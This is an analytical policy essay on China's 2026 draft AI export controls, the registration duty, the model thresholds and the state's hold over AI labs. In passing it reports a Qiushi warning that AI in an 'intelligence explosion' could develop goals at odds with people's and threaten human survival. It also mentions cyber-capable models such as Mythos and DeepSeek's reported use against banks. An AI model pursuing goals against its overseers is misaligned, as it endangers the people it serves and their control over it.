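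Some companies have responded by moving their legal home back to China. According to The Next Web, Moonshot and others began considering this after the Manus decision and after signals that companies registered abroad would find it harder to list on mainland exchanges. There is a small sign that Moonshot has started. In July the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily gave the name of Moonshot's Chinese company as that of an ordinary limited company, but by November *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article on China's open models in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, gave it as that of a joint-stock company. StepFun made the same conversion when it dismantled its overseas structure. Companies also convert to prepare for a listing, so the new name doesn't prove that Moonshot has dismantled its own.

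### The talks in July 2026

Controls on people and deals do little to stop model weights from leaving China, and weights are the easiest to move because they are files. Officials discussed the issue with the companies in July 2026, but two accounts of the talks differ on what the officials were considering.

Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which covers the later rules. The Financial Times described narrower restrictions in a report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Two people involved in the discussions told the newspaper that MOFCOM was considering limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of key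 training data overseas. Foreign customers would still be able to use the models online.

A ban on online access would cut off foreign revenue, while a ban on downloads would mainly end open-weight releases. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. He noted that observers had predicted a turn towards closed models since DeepSeek released R1, but that the open releases had continued.

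### The registration duty already in force

MOFCOM and the science ministry published their proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. The Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requests comments on a draft list of technologies and requires companies to register exports of those technologies immediately, before the list is final.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26.

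Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on MOFCOM's website. This includes exports that had started by 16 October but were not complete. The duty applies in four situations:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
- The exporter licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
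- The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party.
- MOFCOM requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

The clause on changes of control would cover a foreign takeover like Meta's purchase of Manus while the technology was still in China. The last clause is the most open-ended because it lets the ministry extend the duty without rewriting the announcement.

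To register, a company has to identify itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The main items listed in the announcement do not include test results or training costs, so officials might learn where a model is going but not how good it is. The text requires the company to notify MOFCOM, but not to wait for approval before exporting. In practice, a company would be unwise to go ahead with a sensitive export if MOFCOM asked it to wait.

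Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says the system's purpose is to learn about demand for technology exports in advance. In the longer term, it says, the system should let regulators identify and cut off transfers that could endanger national security, including those disguised as ordinary business cooperation.

### What the draft would ban or restrict

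The existing catalogue gives the two ministries this kind of power over other technologies, and they have used it before in a dispute over an AI product. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, so a sale that included TikTok's algorithm would need Beijing's permission.

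The most recent revision, in July 2025, added methods for making lithium batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation, says in a note that this suggests China is confident it leads the world in batteries. That explanation also fits solar power, but it fits AI less well because the best American models are still ahead. MOFCOM's spokesperson instead stressed the danger of AI that writes and alters malicious code, which criminals or hostile groups could use against infrastructure and government systems.

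For AI, the main entries are as follows, according to Rong and Yuyuan Tantian:

| Technology | Banned from export | Export only with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models above any one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performing agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels |
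| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Computing | None named | AI chip design; fast links for large computing clusters |

The Data Security Law has two categories for information whose loss could harm the country: "important data" and the more sensitive "core data". The draft covers any model trained on either, whatever its size.

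A model also falls under the licence requirement if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. Training it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights).
3. Its capability ranks in the global top ten.

The conditions for agents are more detailed. One covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success on the steps. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together, and a third covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools. These two conditions also have their own accuracy requirements.

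Yuyuan Tantian says these numbers spare companies from guessing what regulators want. That is fair for the number of parameters, which a company can count, but the top-ten condition is much less exact because Chinese models rank differently on different tests. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in discussions of the draft, told the account that they were now waiting for clearer practical guidance. They also said officials had adjusted the technical details to reflect companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian has an incentive to report such praise, but what the lawyers said is consistent with companies' success in softening the generative AI rules in 2023.

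The entry on malicious code is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Officials could treat the cyberattack skills of Zhipu's newest open model as an ordinary capability of a large model, which would need only a licence, or they could argue that the model contains a banned technology. Under the second reading, Zhipu could not lawfully publish a successor.

### Online access, published weights and new open releases

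MOFCOM's spokesperson gave a simple test for whether something is an export: does restricted technology move from inside China to somewhere outside it? Xinhua reported how this applies to the usual ways of selling AI abroad:

| How a model reaches foreign users | Treatment once the draft takes effect |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a small version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
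| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud service abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| On other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

Online access is exempt because the weights stay on the developer's servers and only answers cross the border. Moonshot can sell a bank in Singapore online access to Kimi without seeking approval, but it needs a licence to give the bank its own copy of a restricted model that isn't public.

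The ministry promised almost instant permission for new open releases, describing the procedure with a phrase that means roughly "report it and it goes". Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that the rules don't affect models that are already open and that future ones may get automatic licences.

Before October a company could publish weights without telling MOFCOM. Under the draft it would need a licence, which officials currently intend to grant automatically to everyone. They could stop granting it for some models by revising the catalogue again, and the spokesperson said they would keep adjusting the catalogue. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, also argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

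### The test applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test case for the rules because its release spanned the first weeks after the announcement. Moonshot began selling the model on 23 October, a week after registration became compulsory, and published the weights on 4 November.

The size condition is the easiest to check. Science and Technology Daily reported that the earlier Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world. People's Daily now calls K3.1 Pro the largest, so it presumably has at least as many. That is well above the 2 trillion threshold, and meeting any one of the conditions is enough.

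K3.1 Pro may not meet the condition on training. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to train and run. Suppose Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on 36 trillion tokens, the figure People's Daily gives for a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen. To reach the threshold, it would have to use this many parameters per token:

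10^26 ÷ (6 × 36 trillion) ≈ 463 billion

That is about a sixth of 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek's V3 model used about 5.5% of its parameters for each token. At that rate, K3.1 Pro would use about 154 billion, and its training would come to roughly a third of the threshold. Moonshot's real figures may be quite different, but the calculation suggests a Chinese model could reach the size limit long before the training limit.

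K3.1 Pro also seems to meet the ranking condition, because one independent tester placed it behind only one American model at launch. It therefore counts as restricted technology on two grounds.

The online launch on 23 October required no registration, but publishing the weights probably did, because an open licence allows people abroad to use technology from China, and these weights were not yet public. Moonshot has not said publicly whether it registered. On 21 November the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, praised the release and quoted Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, on the importance of Chinese open models, which would be odd if MOFCOM thought the company had just broken its rules.

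The results for other models depend heavily on when their developers published them:

| Model | Condition met | Weights | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size | Public since 27 July 2026 | Outside the controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Size, ranking | Public since 4 November 2026 | Probably needed registration first; the published weights are now outside the controls |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Ranking | Public before the announcement | Outside the controls |
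| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Size | Not public | Licence needed to transfer it; free to sell online |

The sizes of ERNIE 5.0 and DeepSeek's model come from Rong. DeepSeek's has 1.6 trillion parameters, so only its place in the top ten would bring it under the rules. The ranking condition matters most for a future lead, because a developer with a very efficient design could keep its model small and cheap, but a model far ahead of the rest of the world would almost certainly rank in the top ten. However, nobody outside the company can rank a secret model, so officials would have to rely on its size, its training or its data.

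### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The first companies got through quickly. Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration procedure.

English reports made the registrations sound more like permission than the Chinese text does. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The original is closer to saying that they had registered, and had then completed an open release and licensing abroad. This wording suggests that MOFCOM received two registrations and did not block the companies, rather than that it gave formal approval.

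The evidence is also thin. It comes from one post, meant to calm fears of an AI export ban, by an account linked to state media. The post did not identify the models or the foreign recipients, and neither company immediately answered Reuters's questions. Both companies were happy to share the models that were quickly registered, so the two cases reveal little about how MOFCOM would treat a model it wanted to keep in China.

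The comment period closed on 15 November. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, and the duty to register continues until the ministries bring the catalogue into force. The People's Daily article appeared six days after the deadline and gave no hint of a tougher line on open models. It celebrated new releases from Tencent and Meituan and more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. The government's pride in these downloads gives it a reason not to end them.

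MOFCOM may also struggle to run the system. In June Trivium China (2026), a research firm, described a study in which Chinese researchers called the management of the catalogue "weak", opaque and slow. They wanted a structured test for deciding which technologies to restrict, modelled on American export controls. The October draft, with its measurable thresholds, looks like a step toward such a test. But AI companies release new models every few months, so officials would have to keep the thresholds and their own expertise up to date.

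### What officials would know and could stop

The rules would give officials advance notice when a developer plans to send a powerful model abroad and, once the catalogue is final, a veto over the transfer. Both would help the party-state, which might otherwise learn about an open release at the same time as the rest of the world.

The notice comes late, however, because a developer has to register only when it wants to export a model, not when it plans or finishes a training run or discovers that the result is far better than expected. If it keeps the model on its own servers in China and uses it for research, neither these rules nor the domestic registration of chatbots would require it to report the model. It could also sell online access to foreigners without MOFCOM's involvement.

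Companies that rely on foreign computing power are a partial exception. The draft's easier treatment covers computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, but Moonshot rents data centres overseas. If Moonshot sent a restricted model from Beijing to rented servers in another country, it might need an ordinary licence, even if only its own researchers would use the model. It is less clear whether Moonshot would need a licence for a model it trained abroad, since the spokesperson's test is whether technology has left China. New American limits on renting such servers may make the question less important.

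The controls also depend on companies and their staff obeying them. Someone with access to a model's weights could copy them to a foreign server without registering the transfer, and officials might not find out until the model was running there. This is one reason for officials to restrict people as well as technology, since Chinese police can more easily act against a researcher who leaks weights while living in Beijing than against one who has settled in California.

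If a founder with a decisive lead asked to publish the model, MOFCOM could refuse. The model would then stay in China, but the company would keep it, because refusing an export licence does not entitle the ministry to a copy. However, officials would now know that the model existed, and the security services could ask for it under the intelligence and data laws.

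## What leaders and founders say they want from advanced AI

Officials will use their powers over a model only if they know about it and think it matters. In public, China's leaders talk mostly about using AI in industry and making the chips to run it. Several founders talk about building AI that can do almost anything a person can.

### General AI in the national plans

The State Council's AI Plus plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (August 2025), calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan also supports basic research and open-source models, but none of its dated targets is for general AI.

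China's legislature approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one focuses on using it productively.

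China's 15th Five-Year Plan is about 140 pages long and gives general AI less than half a sentence. It says China will "explore" development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. In American usage, AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But a commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the same Chinese phrase has been in AI plans since 2017.

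The verb "explore" matters more than the translation because it commits nobody to a date or a budget. Premier Li Qiang's work report that month, which sets the government's tasks for the year, did not mention general AI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, concludes that officials see general AI as a worthwhile but longer-term pursuit.

### What Xi has said

Xi Jinping sounded more competitive in April 2025, at an AI study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen officials. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he spoke of the need to "win superiority" in AI and to use a "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", which others translate as a whole-nation system. The phrase could describe a centralised project, but in the same speech he wanted companies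 to lead innovation, and the technologies he singled out were high-end chips and basic software.

DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* collects specialists' conflicting interpretations of Xi's speech. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read it as the start of a contest for AI supremacy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Xi wanted to win through adoption, and noted that the government had not put its main resources behind a few handpicked AGI developers. Helen Toner of CSET found no mention of AGI, superintelligence or even large language models in the official summary. The professor who lectured the Politburo that day specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition.

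Xi addressed foreign guests at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", encouraged open-source AI, and said AI must always remain under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably aiming at American chip controls, but three months later Chinese ministries proposed licences for exporting China's largest models.

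### Several races at once

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. In his account, China is running several AI races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get people and companies to use them, and to build them into robots, cars and other machines. The only Chinese effort Chan (2026) compared to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, was the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry. Huawei coordinates a network of chip foundries and equipment makers in that effort, with government support, and Chan did not describe anything similar for models.

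*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid adoption, in which factories and robots produce data that improves the next models. The commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) adds that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware but have pressed them less on how they train their models. The pressure over hardware fits officials' guidance on Huawei and Nvidia chips.

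Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. Judging by her figures, the shortage seems to explain a good deal, since a government whose companies are far behind in computing power has good reason to say that the race is about something else. The largest American training run she lists for 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

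If officials chose the present strategy mainly because chips are scarce, their aims could change quickly once chips became plentiful. A Chinese company would probably need many more chips to take a decisive lead, so the present strategy may be a poor guide to what officials would want by then.

### The reaction to Mythos

Officials took frontier models more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access at a private meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

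In August, unnamed sources said that officials in Beijing saw such models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic had denied China ordinary access. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, the officials planned no immediate action against American developers but were preparing countermeasures. If these accounts are right, Chinese officials can recognise a dangerous capability and want access to it, at least once its developer has announced it.

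Mythos also seems to have changed DeepSeek's plans. The Information reported in June, citing three people familiar with Liang Wenfeng's thinking, that the preview prompted him to raise outside money for the first time. He may have had other reasons, since DeepSeek was short of computing power and had begun to favour state-backed investors who could provide it. The report describes Liang reacting to a competitor and does not suggest that officials told him to raise the money.

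By November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion", or runaway AI progress, AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the article and the reactions to it, quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan calling this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's view. Days later, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short record of their meeting gives little detail.

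If China's leaders believed in an intelligence explosion, they would have a strong reason to watch the country's laboratories for one. So far, the only public evidence that they believe in one is an article.

### What the founders say

Fan and Li report that Liang told at least one group of investors DeepSeek would pursue AGI and keep developing open models. His managers said that research would come before quick profits. In June, DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

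A much fuller account of Liang's views comes from a leaked recording that he has not confirmed. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) contains translated excerpts. Liang was reportedly annoyed by the leak, which makes it more likely that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

In it, Liang says that DeepSeek's next model should first help DeepSeek build the one after it, and only then be useful to everyone else. He says this is the fastest route to AGI. He expects no "critical point" at which AGI arrives, although progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. If he is right, a lead could grow inside the company without any single event for an official to notice.

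Liang also says that the government "won't give me a single cent". But the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek's first round, so he was either speaking loosely or thinking of subsidies. Even so, his remark is hard to reconcile with a state-financed crash programme.

Zhipu also plans to spend the proceeds of a mainland share listing on pursuing AGI, according to Semafor, and it wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But Tang Jie, the professor who led Zhipu to its Hong Kong listing in January, said that month that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

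Founders have reason to exaggerate their ambitions because talk of AGI attracts investors and young researchers. Tang's remark about the gap is more credible because it was unlikely to have helped his company's share price. DeepSeek's record of publishing its weights gives some support to Liang's pledge on open models. But DeepSeek built that record while it was behind, and it would give up much more by releasing a model far ahead of every rival's.

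### Meetings with Xi and Li Qiang

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium at which Li Qiang heard comments on his draft work report. State television's main evening news programme showed Liang there, and he gave a speech, according to the introduction to *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (An, 2025). The next month, he and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had prominent seats at Xi's symposium for private business.

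In April 2025 Xi also toured a Shanghai large-model incubator that housed more than 100 companies, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025).

Somebody in government had evidently noticed Liang before R1 alarmed American investors. A founder who has met both leaders may also find it easier to get a hearing if a ministry or security agency makes demands. A symposium with many guests and television cameras is a poor place to discuss an unreleased model, and nothing public suggests that Liang did so. R1's success still seems to have surprised China's leaders, even though the premier had met Liang on the day the model came out.

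### Does Beijing coordinate the developers?

If Beijing were running the developers as one programme, they would presumably waste less effort fighting one another. In *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), David Lin, a former CIA analyst, describes three kinds of destructive competition. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies poach one another's researchers with offers worth millions. And more than 30 provincial-level governments back their favoured firms, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as a reason for its investments.

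In the leaked transcript, Liang complains that China has far too many companies building foundation models, which spreads resources thin. He expects three or four to survive. Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry are now also developing foundation models.

Fortune (2026), by contrast, describes the large funding rounds as state-backed money for companies the government has identified as national champions. This description fits DeepSeek's first round poorly, but it fits the second somewhat better because a larger share of that money came from the state. Even so, several champions competing for the same engineers are not a coordinated programme.

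Local sponsorship still ties a laboratory to the party-state, and it might help Beijing learn that the laboratory has taken a lead. A city leader who has paid for a laboratory wants credit for producing the next DeepSeek, and can get it only by telling superiors what the laboratory has achieved.

### Pooled computing power

The nearest thing to a national project for AI models is a network for sharing computing power, continued in the Five-Year Plan, that sends jobs to underused data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also writing in the DigiChina collection, sees it as a way to get more out of scarce chips. The network would be of limited use for frontier training, which usually needs all its chips in one place. The Five-Year Plan also raises the possibility of building very large computing clusters, which would suit frontier training much better.

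Local governments are adding a lot of capacity. The city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops in the second half of 2026, according to Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory, is now building AI*. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. If all this capacity worked on a single model at full speed, it would reach the 10^26 operations in the draft export rules in:

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^19 per second) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

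Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of full speed, so two months is more realistic. One city's new capacity could therefore support a very large training run, but only if officials took it from its other users and the chips were in the right place. There is no public sign that they have tried. On research, the Five-Year Plan instead promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners in state-funded projects.

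### How far to trust public statements

Public statements are most credible when officials also spend money on carrying them out. Beijing's talk of self-reliance clearly meets this standard. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay half the usual price for electricity. The Five-Year Plan is better evidence of what leaders want than Xi's speech in Shanghai, because the plan guides officials' budgets and careers, while the speech was meant largely for foreigners.

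Official silence about AGI is weaker evidence, because a secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and leaders who wanted superhuman AI might keep quiet to avoid provoking tighter American controls. A large programme would be hard to hide completely, because it would need scarce chips and well-known researchers whose absence rival companies would notice. A small team inside an existing company would be much easier to hide.

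The legislature approved the Five-Year Plan a month before Anthropic released the Mythos preview, so the plan's cautious half-sentence on general AI can't reflect anything officials learned from that model. Officials also made nearly all their other statements about AI while American models were ahead.

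## Would a company's lead be the state's from the start? The arguments

No Chinese company has yet had a decisive lead in AI, so every answer to this question is partly a guess. American politicians and AI executives mostly write as if the Party would hold the lead at once, on the grounds that no Chinese company can refuse the Party anything. Other observers expect Beijing to steer the company and leave its owners in place. A third group thinks that founders and researchers hold most of what a lead depends on, and that officials would damage it by taking over. Almost everyone agrees that officials have great power over companies, but they disagree about how much control over a lead that power would give officials, and how soon.

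### No company can refuse

The case for saying that the state would have the lead immediately rests on three premises:

1. Officials can order a company to hand over its AI, or to use it as they direct.
2. The company cannot refuse.
3. If a company cannot refuse to hand something over, that thing already belongs to whoever can demand it.

It follows that a Chinese company's lead would be the party-state's as soon as it existed.

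A good deal of American writing assumes that the party-state already has whatever it can demand from a company, but hardly anyone defends that assumption. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which they describe as technology developed "under the authority" of the Party. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Chinese laboratories are "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Party. It argues that if one of them had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Party "would have had first access" to it. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the claim.

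Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses Chinese companies' chips and models in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, but he writes only of "the CCP" or a dictator wielding superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more careful in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, "but they're beholden to an authoritarian government". A year later, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and also listed AI companies as a separate danger. He thus distinguishes a company's power from a government's, though his worry about China is about its government.

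Officials' powers are about broad enough to support this argument, and a founder probably could not hold out for long against a direct order from the security services. The argument's weak point is the assumption that having the right to demand a model is the same as having the model. In Anthropic's example, the developer's own researchers would have had access first, and officials would have had it only after learning that the model existed and asking for it. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quotes a more exact claim from John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, who warned that Chinese AI companies could turn over American firms' data "if they are asked to do so".

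Anthropic also expects that when a model gains a new military capability, the regime controlling it could deploy that capability "in weeks, not years". That estimate assumes the regime already controls the model. It also looks fast for the Chinese army, which in 2023 and 2024 mostly gave suppliers three to six months for even small AI projects.

Aschenbrenner expects a huge Chinese effort "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", in which China builds more power stations and computing clusters than the United States and steals American algorithms. A lead built that way would belong to the state from the start, because the state would have organised it. His argument doesn't apply to a lead that DeepSeek's or Moonshot's staff produced by themselves while officials were still focused on something else. Aschenbrenner also concedes in Situational Awareness that the Chinese government might be incompetent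 or might stifle AI with regulation, though he wouldn't count on either.

A founder might also obey before anyone asks. If Liang Wenfeng assumes that officials will get their way in the end, he may act from the first day as he thinks they would want, leaving no order and no delay to measure. This probably explains some decisions, such as not selling a company to an American buyer. It is a weaker explanation where officials have sent mixed signals. A founder with an extraordinary model could conclude from the Commerce Ministry's talks last summer that Beijing wanted the model kept at home, or from People's Daily that Beijing wanted it published.

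If a company that cannot refuse a state's order does not hold its own lead, then Anthropic's lead belonged to Washington in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on its own American staff. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off worldwide. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos. The department was treating online access as an export, contrary to opinions it had published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, while Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. An American company, too, obeyed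 first and left the legal argument for later, so the two governments' power to stop a release differs mainly in degree. The larger difference, which is close to one of kind, is in what can happen after an order. Anthropic announced what it had done and why, and one of its customers sued to overturn the order. A Chinese company that received an intelligence request would have to keep it secret, and no Chinese court is known to have heard such a case. But neither the order nor the exemption, as Mayer Brown describes them, gave Washington a copy of the weights or a say in Anthropic's research, and a Chinese order that only stopped a release would not give Beijing those things either.

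### Steering before seizure

The 2026 essay in The Cairo Review starts from the same official powers but concludes that Beijing would steer a company first and seize it only if steering failed. Beijing can already influence what a company does through licences, procurement, computing power, partnerships with state companies and informal guidance. Taking the company over would put at risk the engineers, customers and freedom to experiment that made it useful. The essay describes this approach as a "strategic exoskeleton" that the state builds around the industry. The idea resembles Angela Zhang's account of a government that runs innovation like a platform, but the essay pays more attention to what would make officials change course.

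The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures. Several of them already exist in part:

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company becomes strategically indispensable and resists guidance, especially on military or security uses | No public case |
| A model causes a major safety or political incident | Hackers reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks in the autumn |
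| War or acute crisis, or sanctions that threaten access to computing power | New US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres |
| American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other incentives | Arguably met by Mythos in April |
| Officials lose control of computing power through offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign ownership | Moonshot relies on data centres abroad |

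The Cairo Review says the American breakthrough may be the most important of these. Even then, it expects officials to start with measures such as tighter licensing, control over computing power, limits on foreign access to models, and direct instructions.

Events since June fit that forecast quite well. Officials rationed Nvidia chips and proposed export licences for the largest models, and nobody has reported a seizure. According to Knobloch's summary in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, the report that Beijing was consulting companies about these limits treated the talks as a sign that Beijing now regards frontier AI as a national asset that needs state control. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, adds that the discussions covered penalties for leaking or stealing the technology. Limits on unreleased models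 would work only if officials could find out that the models existed. Of the measures on the essay's list, mandatory government access would do most to give the state a lead, but no published rule requires it for a model used only internally.

The steering argument is hard to prove wrong, because almost anything short of expropriation counts as steering. It would fail if officials took over a cooperative company without trying anything milder, and they have had no occasion to do so.

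A bigger gap is that the five conditions don't include a Chinese company pulling far ahead. The closest is a company becoming indispensable *and* resisting guidance, which suggests that a founder who led the world but accepted officials' guidance might keep control for a long time. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) points the other way. It describes a cycle in which leaders reassert control when they feel technologically strong, whether or not a company has defied them. But it refers to heavy-handed *ideological* measures, so the government might tighten limits on what a chatbot may tell the public and still leave the company's research alone.

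If steering is the right description, the state would hold part of a lead. It could influence whether the company published the model, who could leave, and how many chips the company could buy. It would have much less say in which experiments the researchers ran each day, or what they did with the results.

### Founders and researchers have what matters

The third argument is that a government that wanted the lead to last would have to leave most of it with the company. Model weights go out of date within months, so a lasting lead depends on people who know how to build the next model and on a founder they are willing to work for. Heavy official control would make those people leave, slow down or spend their time writing reports.

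The share registers that WireScreen traced support the premise about founders. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and iFlytek. They found that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the company day to day. Local governments mostly use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to align companies with national goals, and the companies help shape the rules.

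They also found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what companies may do with government data, and that companies often prefer public, synthetic or their own data. Many people assume that access to government data is how an authoritarian state rewards loyal AI companies. But if the same findings are true of frontier developers, whose models learn largely from public text and code, officials would gain little by threatening to withhold government data.

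Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is not necessarily autocratic. They acknowledge that public documents do not capture every channel of state influence, and the missing channels are probably the ones officials would use in an emergency. Charters and contracts are good evidence about ordinary business, but they don't show what happens when a security agency takes an interest in a particular model.

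The premise about talent comes partly from The Cairo Review, which argues that Beijing can compel cooperation but not frontier performance. A nationalised laboratory with ample computing power might still fall behind because its best researchers had left and the rest answered to bureaucrats. The essay suggests that officials know this, because planning documents stress pay reform, attracting talent, and movement between companies and research institutes.

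Officials have also made it harder for researchers to leave. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies, and not only employers, have begun restricting travel by people they consider strategically important. A travel ban weakens researchers' threat to leave, though it can't force them to come up with good ideas. An unhappy engineer could still move to a Chinese rival, and David Lin points out that the whole industry lies within a two-hour flight.

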